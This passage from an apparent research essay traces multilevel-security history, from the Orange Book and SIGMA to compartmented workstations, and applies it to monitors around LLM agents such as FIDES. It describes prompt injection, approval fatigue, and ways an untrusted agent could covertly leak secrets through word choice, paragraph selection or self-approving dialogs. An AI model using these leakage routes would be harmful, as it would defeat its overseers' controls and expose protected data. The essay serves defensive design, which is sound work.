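L = H₁ xor H₂ xor R

where xor compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. The device also sends R out through a secret output. On its own the device is perfectly secure, because L looks random to anyone who does not have R. Now suppose an engineer connects the secret output to the second secret input. The connection seems harmless, since it carries secret data to a place that may hold secret data. But H₂ is now equal to R, and the two copies of R cancel:

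L = H₁ xor R xor R = H₁

The first secret input therefore appears on the public output, although nobody changed the device or broke a flow rule.

The cascade problem is a similar failure between whole computers. The rules that accompanied the Orange Book limited how many levels one machine could hold. A B3 system could generally hold Unclassified to Secret, or Confidential to Top Secret, but no system could hold both Unclassified and Top Secret data. If an organisation connects one B3 system of each kind at the Secret level, each machine stays within its limit, but the network holds data from Unclassified to Top Secret. An attacker who defeats the Top Secret machine can move Top Secret data down to Secret, send it to the other machine, and then defeat that machine to move the data down to Unclassified.

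Networks caused further trouble because the model was developed for single machines. Blacker, a set of encryption devices for the US Defense Data Network, took from 1984 to 1991 to reach an A1 rating. Its developers often could not tell which parts of a network were subjects and which were objects. According to Anderson, the main lesson of Blacker was that administrative traffic is extremely hard to fit into classification levels. A network needs acknowledgements, error reports and routing messages to keep working, and these have to travel in both directions. If a Secret machine acknowledges a message from an Unclassified one, it writes down, which the model forbids.

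### Slow evaluation and few buyers

A company that solved these problems still had to satisfy the evaluators. The formal evaluation of Multics ran from December 1982 to September 1985, even though class B2 of the Orange Book was written with Multics in mind. The evaluators found that Multics lacked features that class B2 plainly required, such as records of successful accesses to files. They also found five flaws that each let a logged-in user take over the whole system. All five were programming mistakes rather than design flaws, and Honeywell could easily fix them.

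Senior staff at the centre were dismayed by what one of them, Marvin Schaefer, called an "evaluator revolt". Olin Sibert, who worked with the evaluators, replied in Van Vleck's history that the book should have been written differently if it was meant to say something different.

The final text of the Orange Book left out the examples, so evaluators had to interpret each class without them. IBM's RACF got a C1 rating, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. That requirement was clear from the text, but others were not. Companies and evaluators argued over whether a channel between two running programs was a "named object" that needed access controls, and their online forum accumulated more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents at C2 and B1, where the Orange Book required very little.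 Companies hired people to write these documents, which their own developers did not use.

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which years of development and evaluation made secure products expensive and out of date, buyers chose cheaper and newer ones, and the small market raised prices further. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMPs and never broke even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, so the company dropped the formal proofs.

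Digital's VAX security kernel got further than most such systems. The company conceived it in 1981, had a prototype running in 1984 and began full field tests in late 1989. By then the hardware was slow and costly next to Digital's newer machines, the system didn't support Ethernet, and customers were moving from shared computers to workstations. Export controls would also have hindered sales, even to close NATO allies. Lipner cancelled the project in 1990 because he judged that it would lose money, though some of those involved thought there were enough potential users.

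Commercial demand was too small to make up for the shortage of other buyers. Banks worried more about people altering records than reading them, and they had no system of clearances. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* likewise blames high development costs and a small community of users. The NSA's centre set a lower target and adopted the slogan "C2 by '92", backed by a policy that government agencies handling national-security information must use C2 systems. Class C2 has no labels, so the policy promoted products that could not enforce Bell-LaPadula.

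The Royal Air Force's logistics system shows how a buyer's needs could change before a project was complete. From 1989 to 1999 the RAF spent £500 million on a single stores system for 80 bases. The system was meant to handle ordinary supplies at Restricted, a British level just above Unclassified, and special stores such as nuclear bombs at Secret. The builders used two databases with a one-way link between them. Then the Cold War ended and the government relaxed its classification rules. Almost all the information that was still Secret never changed, such as bomb manuals, so the RAF put it on a CD and locked the CD in a safe. The case suggests that the RAF had not needed a multilevel system, but it is weak evidence about the price of multilevel security, because the £500 million paid for the whole system and Anderson attributes the growth in cost to changing requirements.

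### Did buyers abandon a sound design?

Schell believed the technical approach worked, and in 1979 he told an Air Force audience that a kernel that precisely followed the model would be "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never imagined. Bell helped show that the model could describe a real product. During the Multics evaluation he found nothing linking the system's design documents to the Bell-LaPadula model, so he wrote a table matching each function to the model's rules. The Multics designers corrected the table until they and Bell agreed on it.

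On one view, the buyers were at fault. One participant told MacKenzie and Pottinger that government requests for bids would imply strong security requirements, which officials then waived or watered down. Digital's developers were confident that their kernel could earn an A1 rating, and its field test went well. *Musings on a Book of Orange* (Faigin, 2013) collected opinions from people who had worked with the Orange Book criteria, one of whom wrote that the retreat from their rigour had weakened computer security forever.

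Lipner disagrees. He counts mandatory security and its formal models among the "blind alleys" into which the Orange Book diverted researchers. He also notes that when outsiders began publishing flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products fared no better than others. That finding hardly tests Schell's claim, because few of the evaluated products were rated above B1. The five flaws in Multics don't refute the claim either, because Multics never got the kernel that Project Guardian planned for it, but they do show why a proof of the design was not enough.

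Schell's side is more convincing on whether such systems could work, but it judges the buyers too harshly. The products arrived late, ran on old hardware and often did less than their competitors. The Bell-LaPadula model itself was also part of the problem. In the Navy's Military Message Experiment, an email system built on it proved almost unusable.

Some of this work carried over into later products. In 2014 BAE Systems still sold an updated SCOMP under the name STOP, the only one of the high-security products to survive. Sun added the labels from Trusted Solaris to its standard Solaris operating system. SELinux, which the NSA developed, can enforce multilevel rules, but Red Hat's version of Linux mainly uses it to separate services, so that an attacker who takes over a web server does not also gain control of the machine's other servers. The Orange Book had a wider effect through its lower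 security classes. Faigin credits the C2 campaign with improving the security of Windows NT, on which later versions of Windows are based.

### Do machine-written proofs change the cost?

Researchers have since done what class A2 would have required. The developers of seL4, a microkernel (a minimal operating-system core), wrote a computer-checked proof that its code implements its specification, and later extended the proofs to confidentiality and integrity, as *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) recounts. But that took years of expert work, and verified systems have remained rare because people had to write the proofs by hand.

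Language models now write such proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code proved one stage of a compiler correct in about 96 hours. The researchers gave high-level guidance, occasionally explained a step in plain language and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the formal proof themselves. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that the same agent, given whole lemmas to prove and no special training in theorem proving, outperformed systems designed for the purpose.

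Evidence from seL4 itself is less favourable. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation* includes an seL4 theorem that language models failed to prove, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof checker. But this is only one theorem, and coding agents can work on a proof for far longer.

Nobody has to trust the language model that writes a proof, because a separate program checks every step and rejects mistakes. Using one to write proofs removes much of the labor that kept code proof out of the Orange Book. It also weakens Neumann's objection about new versions. If an agent can repair a proof in days, a company could supply a new one with each release, and evaluators could spend their time on the specification instead of the code.

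The specification remains the hard part. *Pre-QED* (2026) warns that a proof is only as trustworthy as the specification it establishes. It discusses OSS-Verify, which derives specifications automatically from existing test programs. Each proof then covers only the sequence of calls in the test, although other programs may call the code in a different order. McLean's System Z was an extreme case of this problem because it met the formal definition of security but protected nothing. Cheaper proofs also do not address covert channels that the specification omits, or create buyers for multilevel secure systems.

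For agents, the code worth proving correct is the monitor around the language model. A specification could require the monitor to raise the context label as needed whenever an item enters the context, and to block any tool call unless the destination's label dominates the context label. People already verify software of this kind, though the operating system beneath it would need to be verified too. The proof would hold whatever the language model did, because Bell-LaPadula assumes that an untrusted program will leak anything it can. It would not show that the agent's answers are true, or that the agent will ignore a prompt injection.

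A trusted subject needs its own proof because it may break the flow rules. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of a print spooler, the program that sends documents to printers. It handles files at every level, so it must be able to write down, but its builders can state exactly what it should do, which is to send each document to a queue with the right label and never mix two documents. Nobody can state as exactly what would make a language model's summary of a Secret report safe for Unclassified readers. Noninterference is an exact condition, but it would forbid every useful summary, because a useful summary must depend on the report.

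## Why were multilevel systems hard to work with?

In the Military Message Experiment, staff at the headquarters of the US Commander in Chief, Pacific, in Hawaii used an electronic mail system called SIGMA to handle military messages as part of their ordinary office work from May 1977 to September 1979. SIGMA followed a relaxed version of the Bell-LaPadula rules.

The trial began as an attempt to deliver military messages faster. Wilson, Goodwin and Bersoff (1982), in *Military Message Experiment*, trace it to two crises of the late 1960s, over the American ships Liberty and Pueblo, in which long delays in delivering critical messages had made matters worse. According to *SIGMA Final Report*, by SIGMA's developers Stotz, Wilczynski and colleagues (1982), the Navy first proposed a message system that would cost about $40 million and had no interactive mail. In 1975 the Pentagon cancelled that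 system and ordered a trial of interactive mail instead.

### Electronic mail in a Top Secret office

The users belonged to the headquarters' Operations Directorate and shared 25 terminals and seven printers. In *User Interface Multilevel Security Issues in a Transaction-Oriented Data Base Management System*, Ames (1976) planned for about a thousand incoming messages a day. Staff read and filed them, passed them to colleagues and drafted replies. Every outgoing message formally came from the commander, so peers and superiors had to approve a draft before an authorised officer released it.

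SIGMA ran on an ordinary, non-secure operating system, but its designers gave users the same restrictions they would have met on a security kernel. *Design of a Message Processing System for a Multilevel Secure Environment* (Ames and Oestreicher, 1978) describes a screen divided into windows, each with its own security level. One set of lights showed the level of the window the user was typing in, and another showed the highest level on the screen. Each user had up to five programs running: one for Unclassified commands, one for each of the three classified levels, and a trusted subject that could move information to a lower level if the user agreed.

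| What the user wanted to do | What the user had to confirm |
|---|---|
| Open or answer one message from a more highly classified file | The command itself, with a special function key |
| Act on several such messages | The number of messages at each level |
| Lower the classification of some text | The whole text, shown 19 lines at a time |
| Release a message to the military network | That everything in its header was Unclassified |

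A 100-line text therefore took six screens to downgrade.

Interviews at the end of the trial showed that few users understood the purpose of the lights and the confirmation keys, and most found the confirmations annoying. Wilson and colleagues give several reasons. The users who received the first training had moved to other posts before the system worked properly, and later training emphasized security less. Everyone worked inside a Top Secret area, where they rarely had to think about who was cleared for what. They also trusted the computer completely to protect classified material.

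None of the users minded choosing a classification for each new message, and only a few objected to checking text before downgrading it. Officers already did similar tasks on paper. Users resented the key presses caused by the *-property, which has no counterpart in a paper office because people there don't expect a typewriter to leak information.

Lipner concludes that the experiment showed a system based on Bell-LaPadula to be "almost unusable" and hard to use securely. Wilson and colleagues call the security controls tolerable and report that they did not detract from the system's usefulness. They also report that early designs based on the strict model had an unacceptable user interface, so the designers relaxed the model. "Almost unusable" is therefore fair for the strict model but too harsh for the system that people in Hawaii used. Lipner's point about secure use applies to both, since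 people who do not understand a confirmation are unlikely to catch a leak by answering it.

The experiment is harder to interpret because the computers were slow. In tests before the trial, SIGMA responded adequately to only one or two users at a time, and it supported no more than 12 until new hardware arrived in October 1978. Some of the early dissatisfaction therefore had nothing to do with security. The interviews also measured annoyance and understanding, which are poor predictors of whether anyone would have stopped a malicious downgrade.

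### Everyday work under the strict rules

Suppose an officer reading a Secret message wants to send an Unclassified reply. SIGMA's reply command copied the addressees, subject and references from the original. Under the strict *-property, a program that has read the Secret message may not write any of these into an Unclassified one, even though the addresses were already Unclassified. The officer would have to start a new Unclassified message and retype them all. Future users told the designers that this was unacceptable, and the designers added the trusted subject.

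Searching caused similar trouble. A search through a Top Secret file has to run at Top Secret, so its list of results is Top Secret too. If the officer then wants to edit a Secret message from the list, the search program is not allowed to pass the message's number to the Secret program. The officer has to read the number off the screen and type it in. Ames and Oestreicher point out that this also breaks the *-property, because the number still travels from Top Secret to Secret through the officer. They therefore let the trusted subject pass the number down after a key press, and argued that this leaks no more than the typing would.

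Their argument holds for the amount of information that can leak. A number that picks out one of 1,000 messages carries at most about 10 bits, so a malicious program would need at least 13 key presses to leak a 128-bit cryptographic key. The officer would probably also notice if the wrong messages kept opening.

Bell-LaPadula allows a program to write to a higher classification level, but not to learn whether the write succeeded. Most SIGMA commands went to the Unclassified program, which started a classified program to carry them out. If the classified program hit an error, it could not send back a request for clarification, because that would be a write down. Ames and Oestreicher call this the open loop problem. It affects any program that adds to a more highly classified file. The program can't find out that the disk was full or the file had disappeared, so it can't try again or warn its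 user. In SIGMA the trusted subject passed error reports down, but only if the user had pressed a function key since the last report.

The high-water mark can make software fail mid-task. Willis Ware's panel anticipated something like this rule in 1970. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, it wrote that a job's security flag might have to change as the job used more files. Suppose a word processor saves a Confidential draft every few minutes. If the user opens a Secret message in the same program to check a date, the program's label rises to Secret and the next save fails, even though nothing from the message went into the draft. The user can then lose the latest changes or save the draft as a new Secret file. SIGMA avoided this by giving each level its own program with a fixed label, which meant running several programs for every user.

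Labels also drift upward because raising one is easy and lowering one takes work. Most SIGMA users always logged in at their maximum level, though some chose a lower one when a visitor was present or when they wanted to keep more sensitive documents out of a report. The military network labeled each message as a whole, so an Unclassified paragraph copied from a Secret message counted as Secret until somebody reviewed it. The designers considered treating every draft as Top Secret until its author finished it. That seemed easiest for users, but most finished drafts would then have needed a full review, so the designers made authors choose a level at the start. An author who guessed too high had to go through the review or leave the label too high.

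### Security rules for messages

Carl Landwehr, Constance Heitmeyer and John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory argued in *A Security Model for Military Message Systems* (1984) that a message system's security rules should be about messages and the people who send them. They thought designers were instead basing the rules on the operating system's files and processes. Such rules are hard for users to understand, and everyday work keeps requiring exceptions to them.

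Heitmeyer and Cornwell (1985), in *Specifications for Three Members of the Military Message System (MMS) Family*, show how the model would work in practice. It uses the word "object" more narrowly than Bell-LaPadula does, for the smallest item that has a classification, such as a message's subject line. A container, such as a message or a file of messages, has a classification of its own and holds objects or other containers, which may have lower classifications. The main rules are:

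- A user may view an item only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the item's classification, and the system must display that classification.
- A container's classification is at least as high as that of anything inside it.
- Information copied from an object keeps that object's classification, and nobody may copy it into an object with a lower one.
- If a container is marked "Container Clearance Required", a user needs clearance for the whole container to view anything in it.
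- Only a user in the role of downgrader may lower a classification, and only a user in the role of releaser may send a formal message.

These rules solve the problem of the Unclassified reply. An officer may read a Secret message and copy its Unclassified addresses into an Unclassified reply without confirming anything, because the model restricts what people copy rather than what a program has read. *Multilevel Object Security Model* (Sullivan, Lunt and Proctor, 1986) explains that the model has no *-property because its only subjects are people, and the military already trusts cleared people to write at the right level.

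The fourth rule limits this freedom. In all three systems that Heitmeyer and Cornwell specified, messages carried the container mark, so a reader without a Secret clearance could not see even the Unclassified subject line of a Secret message.

The larger problem is that programs still do the copying. If a faulty or malicious editor puts a Secret sentence into an Unclassified reply, it breaks the third rule, and the kernel underneath will not stop it. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that builders would have to verify all the software up to the user interface. Wilson and colleagues estimated that programs like SIGMA contained about half a million instructions and considered it impossible to verify one. Even assuming five instructions per line of code, verification would take 70 to 200 person-years at the proof-writing speeds of the time.

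The message model therefore moves the problem into trusted code. It still improves on SIGMA because its stated rules include downgrading and release, so a proof of the system would have to cover them. Sullivan and colleagues proposed a compromise in which only the component that stores and copies multilevel documents is trusted, not the applications that use it. The Naval Research Laboratory never produced a trustworthy implementation of its own model, so it remained unclear whether users would have found the rules easier to follow.

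### With and without trusted subjects

According to Lipner, all these designers needed trusted subjects to make their systems usable, but adding them made the mathematical model unsound. A proof about the kernel could still show that information moved down only through trusted subjects, but not that what they sent down was harmless. Sullivan and colleagues add that builders often verified trusted subjects less rigorously than the kernel, or not at all.

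How much assurance a system loses depends on what its trusted subject may send. SIGMA's trusted subject had four functions. Two of them, sending error signals and sending lists of message numbers, carried little information, and the user had to act before each transfer. The other two, reclassifying text and releasing messages, were more dangerous because the text could contain anything, so safety depended on a person reading it properly. Ames and Oestreicher could reduce the risk from the first two through engineering, but they had no comparable way to make a person read carefully.

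### Approval prompts for agents

Many agents already ask their users to approve actions, much as SIGMA did. Bell-LaPadula would make them ask far more often. Once an agent has read a Secret document, the high-water mark means that, for the rest of the task, every web search, Unclassified email and request to an outside service is a write down. If a person must approve each one, the agent may ask dozens of times in an afternoon.

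People who see many harmless requests tend to approve the next one out of habit, a problem called approval fatigue. If one request in 500 is harmful, a user who approves everything is right 99.8% of the time and has little reason to change. SIGMA's users are only indirect evidence for this, since nobody measured how carefully they read. But most of them didn't understand what they were confirming, and they assumed the computer was already protecting them. Someone supervising an agent may easily make the same assumption.

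Wilson and colleagues gave two reasons for requiring confirmations. The first was to prevent information from moving down without the user's knowledge, which requires the user to pay attention. The second was to limit how much a malicious program could leak, which works even if the user presses the key without thinking, provided each press releases very little. Approving an agent's email releases much more. A malicious agent could use the choice of words in a few paragraphs to hide the 128-bit key that would have needed at least 13 presses in SIGMA. Even careful reading may not reveal the leak. In the earlier weather email example, the user would see only a public forecast for one port on one day.

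Approval also fails if the agent never asks about the action that leaks, as with Claude Code and the ping command.

The message model suggests that people's attention would be better used if software enforced the rules that need no judgement. For example, software could start Unclassified tasks in a fresh context so that they never need a write down. A person should have to decide only when information is about to be downgraded or released, and should see the recipient, the full text and a list of the classified material the agent had read. SIGMA's users mostly accepted this kind of review, but they were reviewing text written at human speed. An agent can produce drafts faster than anyone can read them, so an organisation that relies on human review would also have to limit how many releases an agent may request in a day.

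## What did compartmented mode workstations show about copying text between levels?

SIGMA put windows at different levels inside one message program. Compartmented mode workstations extended the idea to a whole desktop, where people ran ordinary programs side by side and copied text between them. According to *Multilevel Security*, the demand came from intelligence agencies, whose analysts read Top Secret decrypts and agents' reports but wrote Secret reports for political leaders and officers in the field. An analyst could keep the Top Secret material open in one window while she wrote in another. An enemy might capture the finished report, so it must not reveal its sources.

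*Compartmented mode workstation* (Berger, Picciotto and colleagues, 1990) describes the prototype MITRE used to work out what security such a machine needed. The prototype could run unmodified off-the-shelf software. Its most unusual feature was having two kinds of label instead of one.

### Two labels on every file

The sensitivity label is the ordinary Bell-LaPadula label, which controls access. The information label describes the data itself and "floats", rising as data moves. John Woodward, one of the prototype's developers, compared the two labels in a workshop paper in Nazario's *Security Labels for Open Systems* (1990).

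| | Sensitivity label | Information label |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | The file or program | The data inside |
| Does it control access? | Yes | No |
| Value for a new file | That of the program that creates it | Unclassified, since the file is empty |
| When it changes | Only through a special privilege | Whenever a program reads or writes data |
| After someone empties the file | Stays the same | Returns to Unclassified |

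A file's sensitivity label always has to dominate the level and compartments in its information label.

With sensitivity labels alone, an analyst has to guess a report's level before she starts work, as people writing in SIGMA did. If she guesses too low, she cannot open all her sources, and if she guesses too high, it is hard to tell later which level is right. Woodward gives the example of an analyst who works at her full clearance of (Top Secret, {A, B, C}) but finds nothing useful in compartment C. The system protects her report at that level, but the information label lists codewords only for A and B. She can use this label as a "downgrading hypothesis", a first estimate of the report's correct level.

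Information labels also carry markings that do not fit well into compartments. NOFORN, for example, means foreign nationals may not see a document, but the originator may make an exception for one person. If NOFORN were a compartment, the administrator would need a new compartment for every exception. An information label can display the marking, but the computer does not enforce it.

When a program merges two pieces of data, the system combines their information labels. Oracle's *Information Label Adjudication* explains how this worked in Trusted Solaris, the secure operating system from Sun, which Oracle later bought. The result takes the higher level. Compartments and markings are strings of bits, which the system combines with a logical "or", so that a bit is 1 if it is 1 in either string:

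10100000 or 11010001 = 11110001

Any restriction on either input therefore applies to the result. A permission has to work the other way, because a merged document is releasable to Britain only if both its sources are. The designers therefore reversed the bit for release markings, so that 0 means the marking is present and 1 means it is absent. Since 0 OR 1 = 1, the result loses the marking unless both inputs have it.

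### What happens during a paste

Many of these workstations used the X Window System, in which a program called the server draws the windows and passes messages between the other programs. In ordinary X, the program that receives a paste requests the text from the program that holds it. Nobody has checked that either program is trustworthy. An IBM patent, Carson, Ranganathan and colleagues' *Integrity mechanism for data transfer in a windowing system* (1996), puts a trusted program called the Selection Manager between them. Suppose an analyst wants to copy a sentence from a Confidential window to a Secret one:

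1. She highlights the sentence and pastes it into the Secret window. The Secret program sends the server a request for the text.
2. The server forwards the request to the Selection Manager instead of the Confidential program.
3. The Selection Manager compares the sensitivity labels of the source and the destination. The text would move up, so a dialog box asks her to confirm the upgrade.
4. The Selection Manager creates a hidden window with the Confidential program's label, and that program puts the text there.
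5. The Selection Manager takes ownership of the text, so the Confidential program can no longer change it.
6. The analyst can read the text and set its information label, which may not exceed the destination's sensitivity label.
7. The Selection Manager notifies the audit log and moves the text into the Secret window, where it takes on that window's sensitivity label.

For a paste in the other direction, the Selection Manager first checks whether the user is authorized to downgrade. If she is, the audit log keeps a full copy of what she released.

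Step 5 prevents a malicious program from showing the analyst a harmless sentence and substituting a secret one after she approves it. Carson and colleagues write that SecureWare's rival product allowed this substitution and also let programs receive text before approval. Patent applicants have an interest in faulting competitors, but the attack would work against any design that leaves the source program in control of the text after approval.

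Trusted Solaris had a similar dialog box. In an example from Oracle's *Trusted Solaris User's Guide*, the box shows why the paste needs confirmation, the label and owner of the source and destination, and the type and size of the data. It also shows the text in a scrolling field, which the user can hide. In the successor product, Trusted Extensions, users have 120 seconds to respond, and Oracle lists a separate authorisation for skipping the dialog. Someone who hides the text or skips the dialog approves a change of label without checking what the text contains.

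The two systems also differed in who could paste upward. The Trusted Solaris column follows Oracle's documentation for version 8.

| Direction of the paste | IBM's design | Trusted Solaris 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | Free | Free |
| To a higher label | Any user, after confirming | Only users with an authorisation to paste upward |
| To a lower label | Only users with the downgrading privilege, after confirming | Only users with an authorisation to paste downward |

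### How an upward paste can leak downward

Both systems restricted upward pastes, even though Bell-LaPadula permits upward flow, because the higher program has to send the lower one a request for the text. In ordinary X, this request includes the number of the window receiving the text. A Trojan horse running at Secret with 1,024 windows could choose which one to paste into and so send 10 bits to a Confidential accomplice with each request.

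Carson and colleagues close this covert channel by giving the lower program only the number of the hidden window, which has the lower program's own label. Programs can normally find out which program holds the current selection, so a Secret program could also signal a lower one by repeatedly taking and releasing the selection. The IBM design deals with this by answering "none" when the holder is at a higher level than the program asking.

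The lower program can still detect when somebody requests the text. But the Selection Manager forwards the request only after the analyst confirms the paste, so a Trojan horse needs her to click for every signal it sends. The design lets an administrator turn the prompts off, which removes this protection.

It also fails if software can simulate the user's actions. A contributor to *Unix security additions*, a 1991 Usenet discussion, pointed out that programs in many window systems could do this, so a Trojan horse could cut and paste secrets to a lower level without the user. The remedy is a trusted path, a connection between the user and trusted software that no other program can imitate. The contributor thought this would probably require trusting much of the window system.

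### Why floating labels failed

Anderson considers the floating labels a failure. He says that labels rose too far and too fast when they followed the rules correctly, and that labels that rose more slowly left openings for malicious programs.

A correct information label follows the high-water mark, so deleting text does not lower it. If an analyst pastes a Top Secret paragraph into a draft and removes it a minute later, the label stays at Top Secret because the editing program has already read the paragraph. Owen, Grove and colleagues (2011), in *PRISM*, which describes an Australian design for editing documents at several levels, write that letting labels float "quickly ratchets everything to the highest level" and forces users into risky cycles of upgrading and downgrading.

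An extension of MITRE's prototype shows how a label can miss a flow of information. In *Fine Grained Labeling*, Picciotto and Vukelich (1991) gave every byte of a file its own pair of labels. When a program read some bytes, the program's information label rose to cover them, but checking only the file's length did not change that label. A malicious program that had read a secret number could therefore add that many bytes to an empty file. A second program at the same sensitivity level could check the length and write the number into a new file, whose information label would still be Unclassified. The sensitivity label would keep uncleared readers out of that file, but anyone who used the information label to decide whether to downgrade the file would release the secret.

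Anderson gives no measurements of how fast labels rose in practice to support his judgment. Sun's decision to stop supporting information labels from Trusted Solaris 7 onwards is better evidence. According to Oracle's documentation, the system fixed them all at the lowest value and stopped displaying them. Sun may have had other reasons, such as the work of maintaining them, but it kept the sensitivity labels and the controls on pasting.

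### One window server for each level

Trusted X, a prototype that Epstein, McHugh and colleagues (1993) designed to meet the architectural requirements of class B3, had no information labels. An ordinary X server handles every window on the screen, so a flaw in it can expose all of them. Trusted X ran a separate, untrusted server for each level in use, so a flaw in the Secret server could expose only Secret windows. A small amount of trusted code let users paste from a lower level to a higher one. Text pasted into a Top Secret window became Top Secret. The design kept no record of where text had come from, but its builders had much less code to verify.

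Owen and colleagues later applied the same approach inside a single document. PRISM runs a separate copy of Microsoft Word at each level, while a small trusted component keeps the master document and sends each copy only the text it may show. Every byte permanently keeps the level of the session in which it was typed. To add an Unclassified sentence, the user types it in the Unclassified copy, and it appears in the higher copies. The trusted component rejects any edit from the Secret copy that changes or rearranges Unclassified text, because a malicious program could use the new order to spell out a message.

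This avoids downgrading in everyday work, but it makes editing harder. In the strictest mode, someone working in the Unclassified copy can't see where the Secret passages are and may delete a paragraph that a Secret passage refers to. PRISM can show markers at those places, but then anyone reading the Unclassified copy can tell that Secret text exists.

### Is filling a context window like pasting?

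An agent that reads a Confidential document into a Secret context moves text upward, as the analyst's paste does, and its request can leak information in the same way. IBM's solution does not work for searches. The Selection Manager could substitute a dummy window number because the Confidential program did not need the real one, but a search engine needs the real query. PRISM suggests the better method of copying lower-level text up in advance, so that the agent can search the copy without its queries leaving the higher level.

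The comparison with pasting fails when the agent writes. Trusted software moves pasted characters itself, so it can track exactly where they came from, but a language model can completely reword a Secret sentence or blend it with ten others. Picciotto and Vukelich had the same problem with ordinary programs in 1991. They could label each byte that a program read, but everything the program wrote took the information label of the whole program. An agent's context label likewise applies to everything the agent writes.

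Trusted software outside the model could still do some copying for an agent. The agent would name a paragraph, and the software would copy it with its original label. This guarantees that every word in an Unclassified email comes from an Unclassified source, but the agent could still leak secret information through its choice of paragraphs. There are about 166 million ways to choose three paragraphs from 1,000, so each email could carry 27 bits, and five could leak a 128-bit key. A cleared person made that choice on a workstation. To prevent the leak with an agent, the choice would have to come from a person or from a model that has not seen the secret text, as in designs that keep text in variables hidden from the model that plans the work.

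The most important difference is that workstations never controlled what the analyst remembered. After reading a Top Secret report in one window, she could type a paraphrase into the Secret window, and no label would change because she had not pasted anything. Her employer relied on her judgment to prevent this. An agent's job often consists of this kind of paraphrasing. An agent that read one window and typed into the other could move secrets to a lower level without triggering any of the checks in IBM's design. The workstations' success in controlling pastes is therefore very weak evidence that similar software could control what an agent writes. The monitor has to treat the agent as an untrusted program rather than as a cleared person.

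The safeguards around approval carry over better because they do not depend on how the text was produced. Before an agent's draft goes to a lower level, trusted software can freeze it, show a person exactly what will be sent, withhold it from the recipient until that person approves, and keep a copy. An agent that can operate the mouse could click "OK" itself, so the person needs to approve through a trusted path.

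Using two labels may also suit agents better than it suited workstations. A cautious system would protect an agent's output at the agent's maximum level and show the reviewer the context label as a possible level to downgrade it to. Information labels on workstations kept rising because programs and files stayed in use for a long time, whereas an agent can start each task with an empty context and a low label. But an agent may load far more text than an analyst would paste, so its label can rise much faster within a task. Stored memories keep their labels, so reusing them would bring back the workstations' problem.

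## Can flow rules be enforced around an agent without stopping its work?

The agent in the earlier example could not send its weather email because its context held a Top Secret intercept. If the model that planned the email had never seen the intercept, its context would have stayed Unclassified and the email could have gone out. In several research systems, an ordinary program outside the model now tracks the labels, keeps some text away from the model that chooses the next step, and checks tool calls before they run. The check is deterministic, so the same labels always lead to the same decision, whatever the model tries to do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the labels, the code that propagates them and the monitor as trusted, but not the model.

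These systems were built mainly to stop prompt injection, in which an agent treats text it has read as an instruction. That is an integrity problem, so the published tests provide more evidence about Biba's rules than about Bell-LaPadula's.

### How FIDES keeps text away from the planner

In an ordinary agent, one model reads documents and chooses tools. In 2023 the developer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern, which splits these jobs between two models. A planner calls tools without seeing untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model that has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the text cannot trigger an action directly. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, adds labels to this pattern and hides text from the planner only when the labels require it.

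A program runs the planner in a loop:

1. A tool returns data with a confidentiality label and an integrity label.
2. The program compares these with the context label. If the data would raise the context's confidentiality or lower its integrity, the program stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner may pass the variable to another tool unread, send it to the quarantined model with a question, or open it. If the planner opens it, the context label changes to cover the contents.
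4. The quarantined model's answer goes into a new variable. Its label combines the context label with the labels of everything the quarantined model read.
5. When the planner requests a tool, the program fills in the variables. It then checks the label of the request and the label of each argument against the tool's policy.

A trusted request to message the user's manager can therefore carry an untrusted email as its body.

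Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the hidden text. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no, or a choice from a short list. The answer keeps the label of the text it came from and gets a type that shows how much information it can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain a hidden instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it.

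Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to read three emails and, if one requests a meeting, to add the meeting to the calendar. They trace only the integrity labels. Suppose the emails and the calendar are also Secret, and the user's request is Unclassified.

| Step | New data and its label | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | The request: Unclassified, trusted | Unclassified, trusted |
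| The planner calls the email tool | Three emails, stored in variable A: Secret, untrusted | Unclassified, trusted |
| The quarantined model checks A for a meeting request and may answer only yes or no | The answer, stored in variable B: Secret, untrusted, one bit | Unclassified, trusted |
| The planner opens B and finds "yes" | None | Secret, untrusted, one bit |
| The quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants from A | Event details, stored in variable C: Secret, untrusted | Secret, untrusted, one bit |
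| The planner asks to add C to the calendar | None; the program checks the call | Secret, untrusted, one bit |

The final call passes the secrecy check because the calendar is Secret. It passes the integrity check only if the policy accepts both untrusted event details and a decision that depends on one untrusted bit. An ordinary agent would have read the emails in full at the second step, and anything it did afterwards would have counted as untrusted. If one of the emails contained an attacker's instructions, the worst outcome in FIDES would be a false calendar entry.

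The types record the form of the answers but not how many the planner has opened, so two yes-or-no answers still have the yes-or-no type. A planner could ask 128 such questions about a cryptographic key and learn the whole key, while its context still had the type for one bit. Costa and colleagues can tolerate this because they trust the planner as long as no untrusted text reaches it.

The policies in the tests depart more seriously from Bell-LaPadula by sometimes trusting the planner, which Bell-LaPadula never does. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a tool that sends data out may run if *either* the request came from a trusted context *or* every recipient may read the data. The reasoning is that if the context contains no untrusted text, the user probably wanted the release. But an agent that had read only trustworthy Top Secret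 reports could then email them to anyone. FIDES can require both conditions, as a multilevel system would have to, but the results below do not show how much that would hinder the agent's work.

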